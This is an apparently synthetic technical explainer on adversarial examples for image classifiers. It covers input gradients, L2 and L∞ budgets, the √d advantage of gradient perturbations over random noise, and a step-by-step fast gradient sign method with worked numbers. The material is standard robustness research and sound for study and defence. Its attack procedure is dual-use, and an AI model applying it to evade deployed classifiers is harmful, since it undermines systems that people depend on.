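# Finding invisible image changes that alter a classifier's output: gradient directions compared with random noise

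## How a classifier scores an image and how small changes are measured

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network today, that scores a picture against a fixed set of labels, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Researchers have known since 2013 that adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice can change the highest-scoring label, provided the pattern follows the direction in which the classifier's output is most sensitive. Such a pattern is usually called a perturbation, and it consists of an array of small numbers, one for each number in the picture. An adversarial example is a picture with a small perturbation chosen to make the classifier err. Random noise of the same size usually does almost nothing, so size alone cannot explain the effect.

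Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They ran a photograph of a panda through GoogLeNet, a network that newer designs have since replaced, and got the label "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every pixel value up or down by the same small step, ε = 0.007, using the sign of a gradient to choose each direction (the fast gradient sign method). GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, which suggests that the pattern is not simply a faint image of a gibbon.

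### From pixel values to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An ordinary 8-bit file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level even in the colour channels. Software rescales these values before passing them to the network, often dividing by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The image is then a point x in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation is a short move away from that point.

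The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logit, written Z_c(x) for class c. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(Z_c) / Σ_j exp(Z_j)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For any two classes a and b, the difference is Z_a − Z_b = ln(p_a / p_b), so a reader can estimate logit differences from published probabilities.

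The margin is the logit of the class that the network assigns to the untouched image, minus the highest logit among the other classes. The label flips when the margin falls below zero. In the panda example, the network initially gave "panda" 57.7%, so no other class can have had more than 42.3%, and the margin was at least ln(0.577/0.423), about 0.31. After the perturbation, "gibbon" had 99.3% and "panda" at most 0.7%, so the margin was about −4.95 or lower. The perturbation therefore lowered the margin by more than 5 units, when a drop of somewhat more than 0.31 might have been enough to flip the label.

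The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. Goodfellow and colleagues write it as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's weights. For classifiers it is usually −ln p_y, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. By this formula, the panda's loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96. The loss tends to rise as the margin shrinks, but the label doesn't change at any fixed value of the loss. If the probability of "panda" drops from 99% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51 and the label stays the same.

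### The input gradient

The input gradient is the list of rates at which an output or a loss changes as each pixel value changes, with the model's weights held fixed. It has one entry for each of the d pixel values, so it has the same shape as the image. If an entry is 0.05, raising that pixel value by one grey level, or 1/255 on the scale from 0 to 1, raises the output by about 0.05/255, or 0.0002. The rate holds only for images close to the one used to compute it.

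One way to estimate these rates is to change one pixel value at a time by a small amount, rerun the network after each change, and note the difference. For a colour image of the size above, that takes 150,528 extra runs. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training neural networks, computes all the rates with one forward and one backward pass through the network. It applies the chain rule of calculus, working from the output back to the input.

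Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that went online in 2017, write the result out for a small network with two possible labels. Each hidden unit k multiplies the pixel values by its weights v_k1, v_k2 and so on, adds them up with a constant, and squeezes the sum into a value δ_k between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid. The output unit does the same to the hidden values, with weights w_k, and produces the score g. The rate for pixel value i is

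∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) · Σ_k w_k · δ_k(1 − δ_k) · v_ki

The formula follows the backward pass from left to right. The factor g(1 − g) is the slope of the output's sigmoid, w_k connects the output to hidden unit k, δ_k(1 − δ_k) is the slope of that unit's sigmoid, and v_ki connects the unit to the pixel value. The sum covers every route from that pixel value to the output. All the factors except v_ki are the same for every pixel value, so the program computes them once and reuses them, which is why the backward pass takes much less computation than brute force. Small slopes can also greatly shrink the gradient. A sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at its midpoint but only about 0.01 when its output is 0.99, so a unit in that state contributes little.

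For a linear classifier with the score g = w·x + b, the input gradient is the weight vector w for every image. In a network, the gradient depends on x, so it has to be computed separately for each image.

Training relies on the same backward pass. Patterson's *Adversarial Examples*, a short set of teaching slides, compares the training update with the one used to search for an adversarial example. Training takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights, while the search takes the gradient with respect to the pixel values and changes the image. Training moves the weights to lower the loss, usually averaged over a batch of images. The search typically raises the loss on a single image and leaves the model unchanged.

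### Norms, budgets and grey levels

The perturbation r is the altered image minus the original. Researchers usually measure its size with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(r_1² + r_2² + … + r_d²). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |r_i|. The budget ε is the largest norm that a perturbation may have.

The two norms allow quite different patterns of change. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value in the picture change by up to 8 grey levels. An L2 budget limits the total change but not how it is spread across the picture. If a perturbation adds or subtracts exactly ε at each of the d positions, the squares sum to dε² and the L2 norm is ε√d. With ε = 8/255 and d = 150,528, that is 0.0314 × 388, or about 12.2. An L2 budget of 12.2 therefore allows this even perturbation, which gives the whole picture a faint texture. It also allows about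 148 pixel values to change from 0 to 1 while the other 150,000 stay the same, which produces some glaring dots.

An L2 value means little without the image size because of the factor √d. The table gives a few examples for pixel values between 0 and 1, comparing the colour image above with a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels.

| Change to every pixel value | ε | L2 norm, d = 150,528 | L2 norm, d = 784 |
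|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 0.0039 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 grey levels | 0.0157 | 6.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 grey levels | 0.0314 | 12.2 | 0.88 |
| 16 grey levels | 0.0627 | 24.3 | 1.76 |

In practice, these norms are upper limits. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the software clips any that fall outside that range, and the norm of the actual change may be slightly smaller.

The size of a change can also be measured by the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Biggio and colleagues limited this sum to 5,000 grey levels for 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. That is enough to change every pixel by about 6 levels, or to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) presents separate attacks for three distance measures that earlier papers had used. A search tuned to one norm may not do well under another, and readers can't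 interpret a reported ε unless they know which norm it refers to.

Interpreting the size of a change also requires knowing the scale of the pixel values. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the panda's change of 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after conversion to GoogLeNet's numbers, or about one grey level. Multiplying 0.007 by 255, as one would for values between 0 and 1, gives 1.8 grey levels, which is too high because GoogLeNet's inputs cover a wider range. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* describes a smaller change, in which the experimenters altered the 32-bit numbers that go into the network by too little to change the 8-bit version of the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also says that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the perturbation. These accounts do not quite match Goodfellow's,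 because an 8-bit file can store a change of one full bit. In all of them, the change is at or below the precision of an ordinary image file, and saving the picture might erase it.

At the other end, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits with values from 0 to 1, which is about 64 grey levels. They defended the choice by arguing that each pixel of a digit is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. In the same paper, then, ε stands for a change of one grey level in one case and about 64 in another. A norm is only a rough guide to whether a change is visible.

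### What counts as success, and with what access

A perturbation can flip the label or only shift a score. Flips are easy to count, but they depend heavily on where the image started. A perturbation that lowers the margin by 2 flips the label of an image with a margin of 1 but not that of an image with a margin of 3, even though it affects the network equally in both cases. The change in the margin or in a logit is therefore more informative than the label for comparing two kinds of perturbation. Biggio and colleagues also looked beyond flips, because a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the decision boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly. They concluded that an attacker does better to push the score as far into the wrong class as the budget allows.

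An attack may also aim for a particular wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call such an attack targeted, and call it non-targeted when any error will do, though "untargeted" is more common. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year review of the field, uses "error-specific" and "error-generic" for the same pair and notes that a simple gradient search solves both when the classifier is differentiable. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, while a targeted one can lower the loss for the chosen label. The panda attack was untargeted, since its gradient came from the loss for the correct label and "gibbon" was just the class that ended up with the highest score. Succeeding at a targeted attack is at least as hard, because any image that gets the chosen wrong label also meets the untargeted goal.

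All of this requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and weights, because backpropagation needs them to compute the input gradient exactly. Someone outside a commercial service may have access to its outputs only. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes between queries that return scores and queries that return only the final decision. Scores let an outsider measure shifts too small to change the label, which the decision alone would not show. The outsider can also train a substitute model, compute gradients on it, and try the resulting images on the real model.

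### Where the finding came from

People were trying to evade trained classifiers before modern deep learning. Biggio and colleagues cite earlier work that covered linear classifiers and a limited family of others. Their method required only a differentiable score, so it also applied to neural networks and to support vector machines, a popular type of classifier at the time. It moved the input step by step against the gradient of the score and pulled it back whenever it went beyond the permitted distance.

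They demonstrated it first on a linear support vector machine trained on 100 examples to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. After 500 steps of 10 grey levels each, the altered 3 looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as one. Their second test used a detector that identified malicious PDF files from keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, and adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to get a file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector, who trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real one, succeeded only slightly less often. Neither test measured whether a person would notice the change.

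*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes to an image too small to see could alter a deep network's prediction. Szegedy and colleagues found these changes by adjusting pixel values to increase the network's prediction error, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same perturbation could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data, which is evidence against the effect being an accident of one training run. Shallow softmax regression, which computes its logits directly from the pixel values with no hidden layers, had the same weakness.

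## Why a gradient direction moves the score further than random noise

The input gradient is enough to calculate how much further a perturbation along it moves the score than random noise of the same size. Let f(x) be the margin of an image x, and from here on let g be the input gradient of that margin. For a small perturbation r,

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + g·r, where g·r = g_1 r_1 + g_2 r_2 + … + g_d r_d

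This is the first-order approximation. Each term multiplies the change in one pixel value by the rate for that value, and the sum is the change in the margin. The formula is exact at any distance for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it holds only near the image. The more sharply the network's response curves, the smaller the region where the formula holds.

Someone who knows g can make every term negative by moving each pixel value against the sign of its rate. Random noise is unrelated to g, so about half of its terms lower the margin and half raise it, and the total stays close to zero.

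### Equal L2 norm: a factor of √d

The dot product g·r also equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖r‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between g and r. A perturbation of a given length therefore lowers the margin most when it points exactly against the gradient, where cos θ = −1 and the drop is ‖g‖₂ · ‖r‖₂. For random noise of the same length, the size of the change depends on how large cos θ usually is.

If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along g, cos θ is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of cos θ (its root mean square) is therefore 1/√d.

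For a colour image with d = 150,528, √d is 388. A typical random direction lies within about 0.15 degrees of a right angle to the gradient, and it moves the margin 1/388 as far as the gradient direction does. This ratio doesn't depend on the individual entries of g, so it is the same for every classifier. Trying many random directions hardly helps, because in so many dimensions cos θ follows a bell curve very closely, and only about one random direction in 3.5 million lowers the margin by more than five times the typical amount.

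### Equal L∞ norm: a factor of up to √d

Under an L∞ budget, the margin falls most when every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each term then contributes −ε|g_i|, so the margin drops by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rates. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the same quantity as ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixel values. If the average weight size stays the same, the drop grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while no pixel value changes by more than ε.

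The random noise used for comparison adds or subtracts ε at each pixel value with equal probability, independently of the others. Pixel value i then contributes +εg_i or −εg_i to the change in the margin, so its contribution has mean zero and variance ε²g_i². Because the contributions are independent, their variances add up to ε²‖g‖₂², and the total change has a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂. The gradient-sign step changes the margin by ε‖g‖₁, which is larger than this standard deviation by a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂.

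Unlike the L2 factor, this one depends on the classifier. If all the rates have the same absolute value, it is √d, or 388 in the example. If the classifier looks at one pixel value only, it is 1, because the coin toss for that pixel value has the same size as the deliberate step and only the sign is left to chance. If the rates follow a Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation s, their average absolute value is s√(2/π), which gives

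‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ ≈ d·s·√(2/π) / (s√d) = √(2d/π)

and this comes to 310 for d = 150,528. A gradient with more entries near zero and a few larger ones has a lower factor. With a Laplace distribution, for example, it is √(d/2), or 274. Anyone with white-box access can calculate the factor for a real image by dividing one norm of its gradient by the other.

### A linear score with 150,528 weights

Suppose a linear classifier has one weight for each pixel value, and the weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average absolute weight is then 0.00798, so ‖w‖₁ is about 1,201. If an image has a margin of 5, the gradient-sign step flips the label at ε = 5/1,201 = 0.00416, which is 1.06 grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

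Each pixel value changes the score by only about 0.00003 (0.00798 × 0.00416). But there are 150,528 pixel values, and their contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to about 5.

Random noise of ±1.06 grey levels changes each pixel by exactly as much as the gradient step does, 0.00416 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since ‖w‖₂ is about 3.88, the noise typically moves the margin by 0.00416 × 3.88, or about 0.016, which is 310 times less than the gradient step does. Even the most damaging of a million random patterns would lower the margin by only about 0.08. To typically shift the margin by 5, the noise would have to change each pixel by 1.29, which is more than the full range of the scale.

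Random noise mostly cancels out, as heads and tails do in a long series of coin tosses. If all the weights had equal size, the noise would push the margin down at about half of the 150,528 positions and up at the rest. Only the surplus on one side would move the margin, and it is typically about 388 positions, or 0.26% of the total.

Random noise is as likely to make a linear classifier more confident in the current class as less. Every noise pattern r has an equally likely mirror image −r, and if one lowers the margin, the other raises it by the same amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that noise often lowers the loss for this reason. With many classes the split is not exactly even, because the noise can flip the label by raising any of several competing logits.

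The choice of norm also affects the perturbation in this example. The shortest perturbation in L2 is proportional to the weights and has a length of 5/3.88, or 1.29. The gradient-sign step is 25% longer, at 1.62, but it keeps every change at 1.06 grey levels, whereas the L2 perturbation changes a few pixel values by about 4.

### How much noise it takes to flip the label

Let r* be the shortest perturbation that reaches a linear classifier's decision boundary. Random noise has to be longer than r* to flip the label, and how much longer depends on how often it has to succeed. Noise of length ℓ moves the margin by an amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation ℓ‖g‖₂/√d, where g is the margin's gradient and d is the number of input dimensions. For a share μ of the noise patterns to flip the label, the noise needs a length of √d · ‖r*‖₂/z, where z is the number of standard deviations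 that cuts off a tail of size μ. The table applies this formula to three image sizes.

| Share of noise patterns that flip the label | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 × | 18 × | 126 × |
| 1% | 12 × | 24 × | 167 × |
| 10% | 22 × | 43 × | 303 × |
| 25% | 42 × | 82 × | 575 × |

Each entry is the required noise length as a multiple of the shortest perturbation. For a linear classifier with two classes, at most 50% of noise patterns can change the predicted class, however long they are, because the other half move the score away from the decision boundary.

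Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a version of this with explicit limits in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Their result concerns the longest random noise that flips at most a share μ of the labels. For any linear classifier with two classes and any μ below 1/12, its length is between √d/√(2 ln(2/μ)) and √d/√(1 − 12μ) times the average length of the shortest perturbation that flips a label. At μ = 1%, the limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d, and the 0.43√d on which the table is based lies between them. For images of 50 × 50 pixels, the lower limit is about 15.

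They also measured both quantities on handwritten 4s and 5s from MNIST, the standard collection of digit images, after scaling each image to a length of 1. For a linear support vector machine, the shortest perturbation averaged 0.08 and the noise length at a 1% flip rate averaged 0.97, which gives the ratio of 12 in the table. The noise was almost as long as the image, and longer than the average distance of 0.72 from a digit to the nearest example of the other digit. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, support vector machines with polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3, had ratios of 11 and 10, so the flat-boundary calculation still gave a good estimate for them.

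The same formula can be used to calculate the distance to the boundary from the failure rate under noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each pixel value has a length of about σ√d, so √d cancels and the distance is σz. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works this out for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 5.54. If a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy images wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, about 1/24 of the length of the noise.

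To test whether neural networks fit this prediction, Ford and colleagues used a gradient search to find the nearest error they could. For one panda image, adding noise of length 31.4 made the network answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "miniature poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When they accepted any wrong label, the search found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The noise test for "miniature poodle" therefore gave a fair estimate for that class but did not reveal the much closer boundary with "indri". Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most test images lay close to the linear prediction. A network trained on perturbed images deviated most, with boundaries further away than predicted.

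### Sparse, dense and uneven noise

Random noise does not have to be equally strong everywhere, or limited by an L2 norm. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the comparison to a whole family of norms. For a linear classifier and an L_p norm, the ratio of random to minimal perturbation size is of the order of

d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂, with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1

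With p = 2, the weights cancel, leaving √d. With p = ∞, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the factor found above for coin-toss noise, and for random weights they obtained the same √(2d/π). Their L∞ noise is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, so its effect is weaker than that of ±ε noise by a factor of √3. In the worked example, the gradient-sign step would therefore move the score about 536 times as far as this noise at an equal budget. Anyone reporting such a comparison should say which kind of noise they used.

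With p = 1, the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The best perturbation puts the whole change into the pixel value with the largest weight, while random noise spreads it over many positions. For random weights, the best perturbation moves the score about √(2d ln d) times as far as random noise, or roughly 1,900 times as far for d = 150,528. That figure assumes that a single pixel value can change without limit, but a real one cannot go beyond black or white.

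Franceschi and colleagues tested the formula on a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. They fitted one constant to those results, then used the same constant for VGG-19, a deep network with 19 layers of weights, on 200 ImageNet photographs. The estimates were still accurate for all the norms they tried. This is fairly strong evidence for the formula, because they had no free parameter to adjust for the deep network.

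The formula also predicts how coarsely an image's pixel values can be rounded before the classifier's label changes. Rounding acts much like random L∞ noise because the rounding errors are mostly unrelated to the gradient. On 8,000 ImageNet photographs, the prediction was close to the measured limit. Most images kept their label even at 3 bits, where the damage is easy to see.

Noise can move the score further if it lines up with the gradient. For Gaussian noise, Franceschi and colleagues found that the factor depends on how much of the noise's variance lies along w. It is √d when the variance is the same in all directions, and lower when the noise is concentrated where the classifier is sensitive. They tried noise that affected only nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs. The measured factor mostly stayed between the predicted ½√d and 2√d, but it exceeded the upper limit for some images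 with large white areas. They suggest this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are not independent of the gradient.

### Noise that is mostly random

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines semi-random noise, which covers the cases between a random direction and the worst direction. It is the smallest perturbation that flips the label and can be made by combining m randomly drawn directions. With m = 1, this is ordinary random noise, except that the perturbation may go either way along the line. With m = d, the number of input dimensions, it is the smallest perturbation in any direction that flips the label.

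They proved that the shortest semi-random perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. For a linear classifier, this follows from extending the earlier symmetry argument. The m directions span a subspace, and only the part of the gradient in that subspace can change the score. Each of the d coordinates holds on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so m of them hold m/d. The part of the gradient in the subspace is therefore about √(m/d) times as long as the full gradient, and the perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times as long to change the score by the same amount.

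Because of the square root, even a little choice of direction makes the required perturbation much shorter. When m is 1% of d, it needs to be only 10 times as long as the shortest one. On a 150,528-value image, the factor drops from 388 with one random direction to 123 with 10. Fawzi and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cauliflower, which they perturb until VGG-F, an early ImageNet network, labels it "artichoke". Purely random noise has to be plainly visible to change the label, a combination of 10 random directions is much fainter, and the worst-case perturbation is fainter still.

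The theorem gives a range that contains the distance with a given probability, and the range narrows as m grows. At m = 1, the median distance for a linear classifier is about 1.5√d times the minimum, but one random line in twenty is so nearly parallel to the boundary that the distance along it is more than 16√d times the minimum. At m = 1,505 (1% of 150,528), the distance for a linear classifier with 1,000 classes is between 0.92 and 1.10 times the predicted value with at least 95% probability.

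To test the prediction on neural networks, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 random images for each network and drew a new subspace for each image. They searched for the shortest perturbation inside the subspace and the shortest one overall, then divided the ratio of the first length to the second by √(d/m). A value of 1 means the prediction was exact. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

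| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/36 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

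The averages stay between 1.00 and 1.10. The results for MNIST scatter the most, which makes sense because 1% of 784 pixel values leaves only about 8 directions to combine. The table doesn't reach m = 1, so it supports the √d rule for pure noise only by extrapolation. The networks are also old, and LeNet is a small design from the 1990s.

The directions don't have to look like noise. In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues replaced the random directions with copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions, with d/m at 228. Adding a faint combination of these words to a photograph made the network classify it as "pineapple", though the photograph looked unchanged. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because the words are not random directions.

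### When the boundary bends

Random noise has to be large to reach the boundary, and a boundary that looks flat near the image may curve over that distance. For networks, the theorem therefore includes a condition on curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply bent point, so a larger ball means a gentler bend. For the theorem to hold, the ball's radius must be at least about 5d/m times the distance from the image to the boundary, which is 500 times that distance when m = d/100.

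The factor d/m comes from how far a curved boundary departs from its tangent plane. If the nearest boundary point is at distance r, semi-random noise travels about r√(d/m), almost parallel to the boundary. Over a sideways distance L, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about L²/(2R), which here is r²d/(2mR). When R = 5rd/m, this is a tenth of r, small enough that the calculation for a flat boundary still holds approximately. The condition is very strict for a single random direction (m = 1). On an image with d = 150,528 values, R must be more than 750,000 times r.

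Fawzi and colleagues could not measure this curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries looked nearly straight except where regions of different classes met at a corner. The condition allows such corners because it applies to two classes at a time. A few slices could miss a sharp bend elsewhere, so the close match between predicted and measured distances is better evidence that these networks behave as if the condition held.

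If the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, and its estimate of the noise needed can be too high or too low. Less noise is enough to cross a boundary that curves towards the image, while a boundary that curves away takes more noise or is never reached. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) uses curvature towards the image to explain why a single small pattern can flip the labels of many different images. Its proof requires the boundary to curve towards many images along a shared set of directions.

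Such directions appear to be rare. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and strongly curved in very few. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) finds that moving along the flat directions barely changes any class score over a wide range of magnitudes, while the few curved directions carry most of the information about the class. A random direction is made up almost entirely of flat directions, which is why the estimates for random noise can be accurate even though the boundary is strongly curved in other directions.

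Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) support this with newer measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, which examined ResNets, a more modern type of network, on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that reached the decision boundary, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The boundary was much more curved within the subspace of these directions than within random subspaces. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and for an ordinarily trained network even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see.

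A linear classifier could not produce that result. With ten classes, it has nine boundaries around the current class, and their gradients span at most nine dimensions. Moving at right angles to all nine gradients leaves the margin unchanged. The 50 short perturbations that Paiton and colleagues found must therefore depend partly on curvature, and the gradient at the clean image does not reveal all of them. Researchers dispute whether near-linear behaviour is nevertheless the main cause of adversarial examples. The √d comparison requires only that the boundary be nearly flat along random directions, and 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available.

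Ford and colleagues apply a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to the noisy copies of an image and get a result that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within σz of an error. The typical distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original and at most 0.23 from an error. The inequality applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean image itself could be much further from an error.

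## Computing a perturbation in one gradient step

Someone with white-box access can compute a perturbation from a single input gradient in five steps:

1. Choose an output to raise or lower, such as the loss or the margin.
2. Compute the input gradient of that output.
3. Turn the gradient into a perturbation that uses up the budget ε.
4. Add the perturbation to the image and clip any pixel value that leaves the valid range.
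5. Run the network on the altered image and compare the new output with the old one.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which turned the panda into a "gibbon", is the best-known version. Its output is the loss J for the correct label y, and its budget is an L∞ budget:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)))

Here ∇ₓ J is the input gradient of the loss, and the sign function replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0.

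### Four pixels by hand

Suppose a linear classifier takes four pixel values as input. It has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and no constant term, and it outputs "A" if the score w·x is positive and "B" if it is negative. For the image x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the label is "A". The gradient of the score with respect to x is w.

To lower the score with an L∞ budget of 0.05, we subtract 0.05 · sign(w) from the pixel values. The first and third values fall by 0.05, and the other two rise by the same amount. The score drops by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 3) = 0.325 to −0.025, which flips the label to "B".

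Of the 16 ways to add or subtract 0.05 at four positions, only this one flips the label, so a random pattern succeeds one time in 16. The next best pattern moves the third pixel value the wrong way and leaves the score at 0.025. With so few pixels, random noise is not much weaker than the gradient step. It typically moves the score by 0.19, about 59% as far.

The sign step has an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the best perturbation is −0.1 · w/‖w‖₂. Since ‖w‖₂ is 3.775, the score drops by 0.377 to about −0.077.

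| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −3 | |
| Original image | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| After the sign step | 0.450 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.150 | −0.025 |
| After the L2 step | 0.447 | 0.626 | 0.387 | 0.179 | −0.077 |

The L2 step changes the classifier's output more because it puts most of the change into the fourth pixel value, which has the largest weight. That value moves by 0.079, more than the L∞ budget allows.

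### Which output to differentiate

FGSM normally uses the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y. Inserting the softmax formula and differentiating gives

∇ₓ(−ln p_y) = Σ_{c≠y} p_c · (∇ₓZ_c − ∇ₓZ_y)

The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of directions, one for each competing class, with each weight proportional to that class's current probability. With two classes there is only one direction, so the loss and the margin give the same sign step. In the four-pixel example, a sigmoid would turn the score of 0.3 into a probability of 57.4% for "A". The gradient of the loss would then be −0.426w, so adding its sign is the same as subtracting the sign of w.

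The choice between the loss and the margin matters more when there are many classes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that a single perturbation usually can't align with the weight vectors of all the classes. The gradient of the loss combines the directions for all of them, whereas the gradient of the margin targets only the runner-up. The runner-up isn't always the class that needs the smallest perturbation. Suppose it trails by 2 logits and the L1 norm of the gradient of that difference is 500. By the linear approximation, it catches up at ε = 2/500 = 0.004. A class that trails by 3 logits with a norm of 1,000 needs only ε = 0.003. Checking every class takes one backward pass per class.

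A single logit is the simplest output to differentiate, but lowering the predicted class's logit doesn't necessarily bring the label closer to changing. If a step lowers the logit of "panda" by 2 and every other logit by 3, the margin in favor of "panda" grows by 1. Using a single logit makes sense when the experimenter wants to change that score regardless of the label.

An untargeted attack adds the step, while a targeted attack uses the loss for the chosen wrong label t and subtracts the step. *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense* (2020) gives both formulas and adds that an attacker could do both at once. For a targeted attack, the margin becomes the highest logit among the other classes minus Z_t, and the step should lower it. In *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018)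 differentiate this margin but clip it from below at −κ, so the gradient becomes zero once Z_t exceeds every other logit by κ.

An untargeted attack also needs a value for y. This is usually the correct label, but the network's prediction for the clean image also works and is the natural choice when testing whether the output changes.

### Turning the gradient into a step

As long as the linear approximation holds, the sign step is the best perturbation for an L∞ budget, and the normalised gradient, ε · g/‖g‖₂, is the best for an L2 budget. Adding ε · g without normalising makes the size of the change depend on how steep the output is, so ε is no longer a budget. Zhang and colleagues normalise for this reason. The FGSM equation printed in Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, lacks the sign function, so anyone who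 programs it as printed gets the unnormalised step. *Foolbox* (2017), another software library, offers an attack that uses the raw gradient but searches for the smallest multiple that flips the label, so the scale of the gradient doesn't matter.

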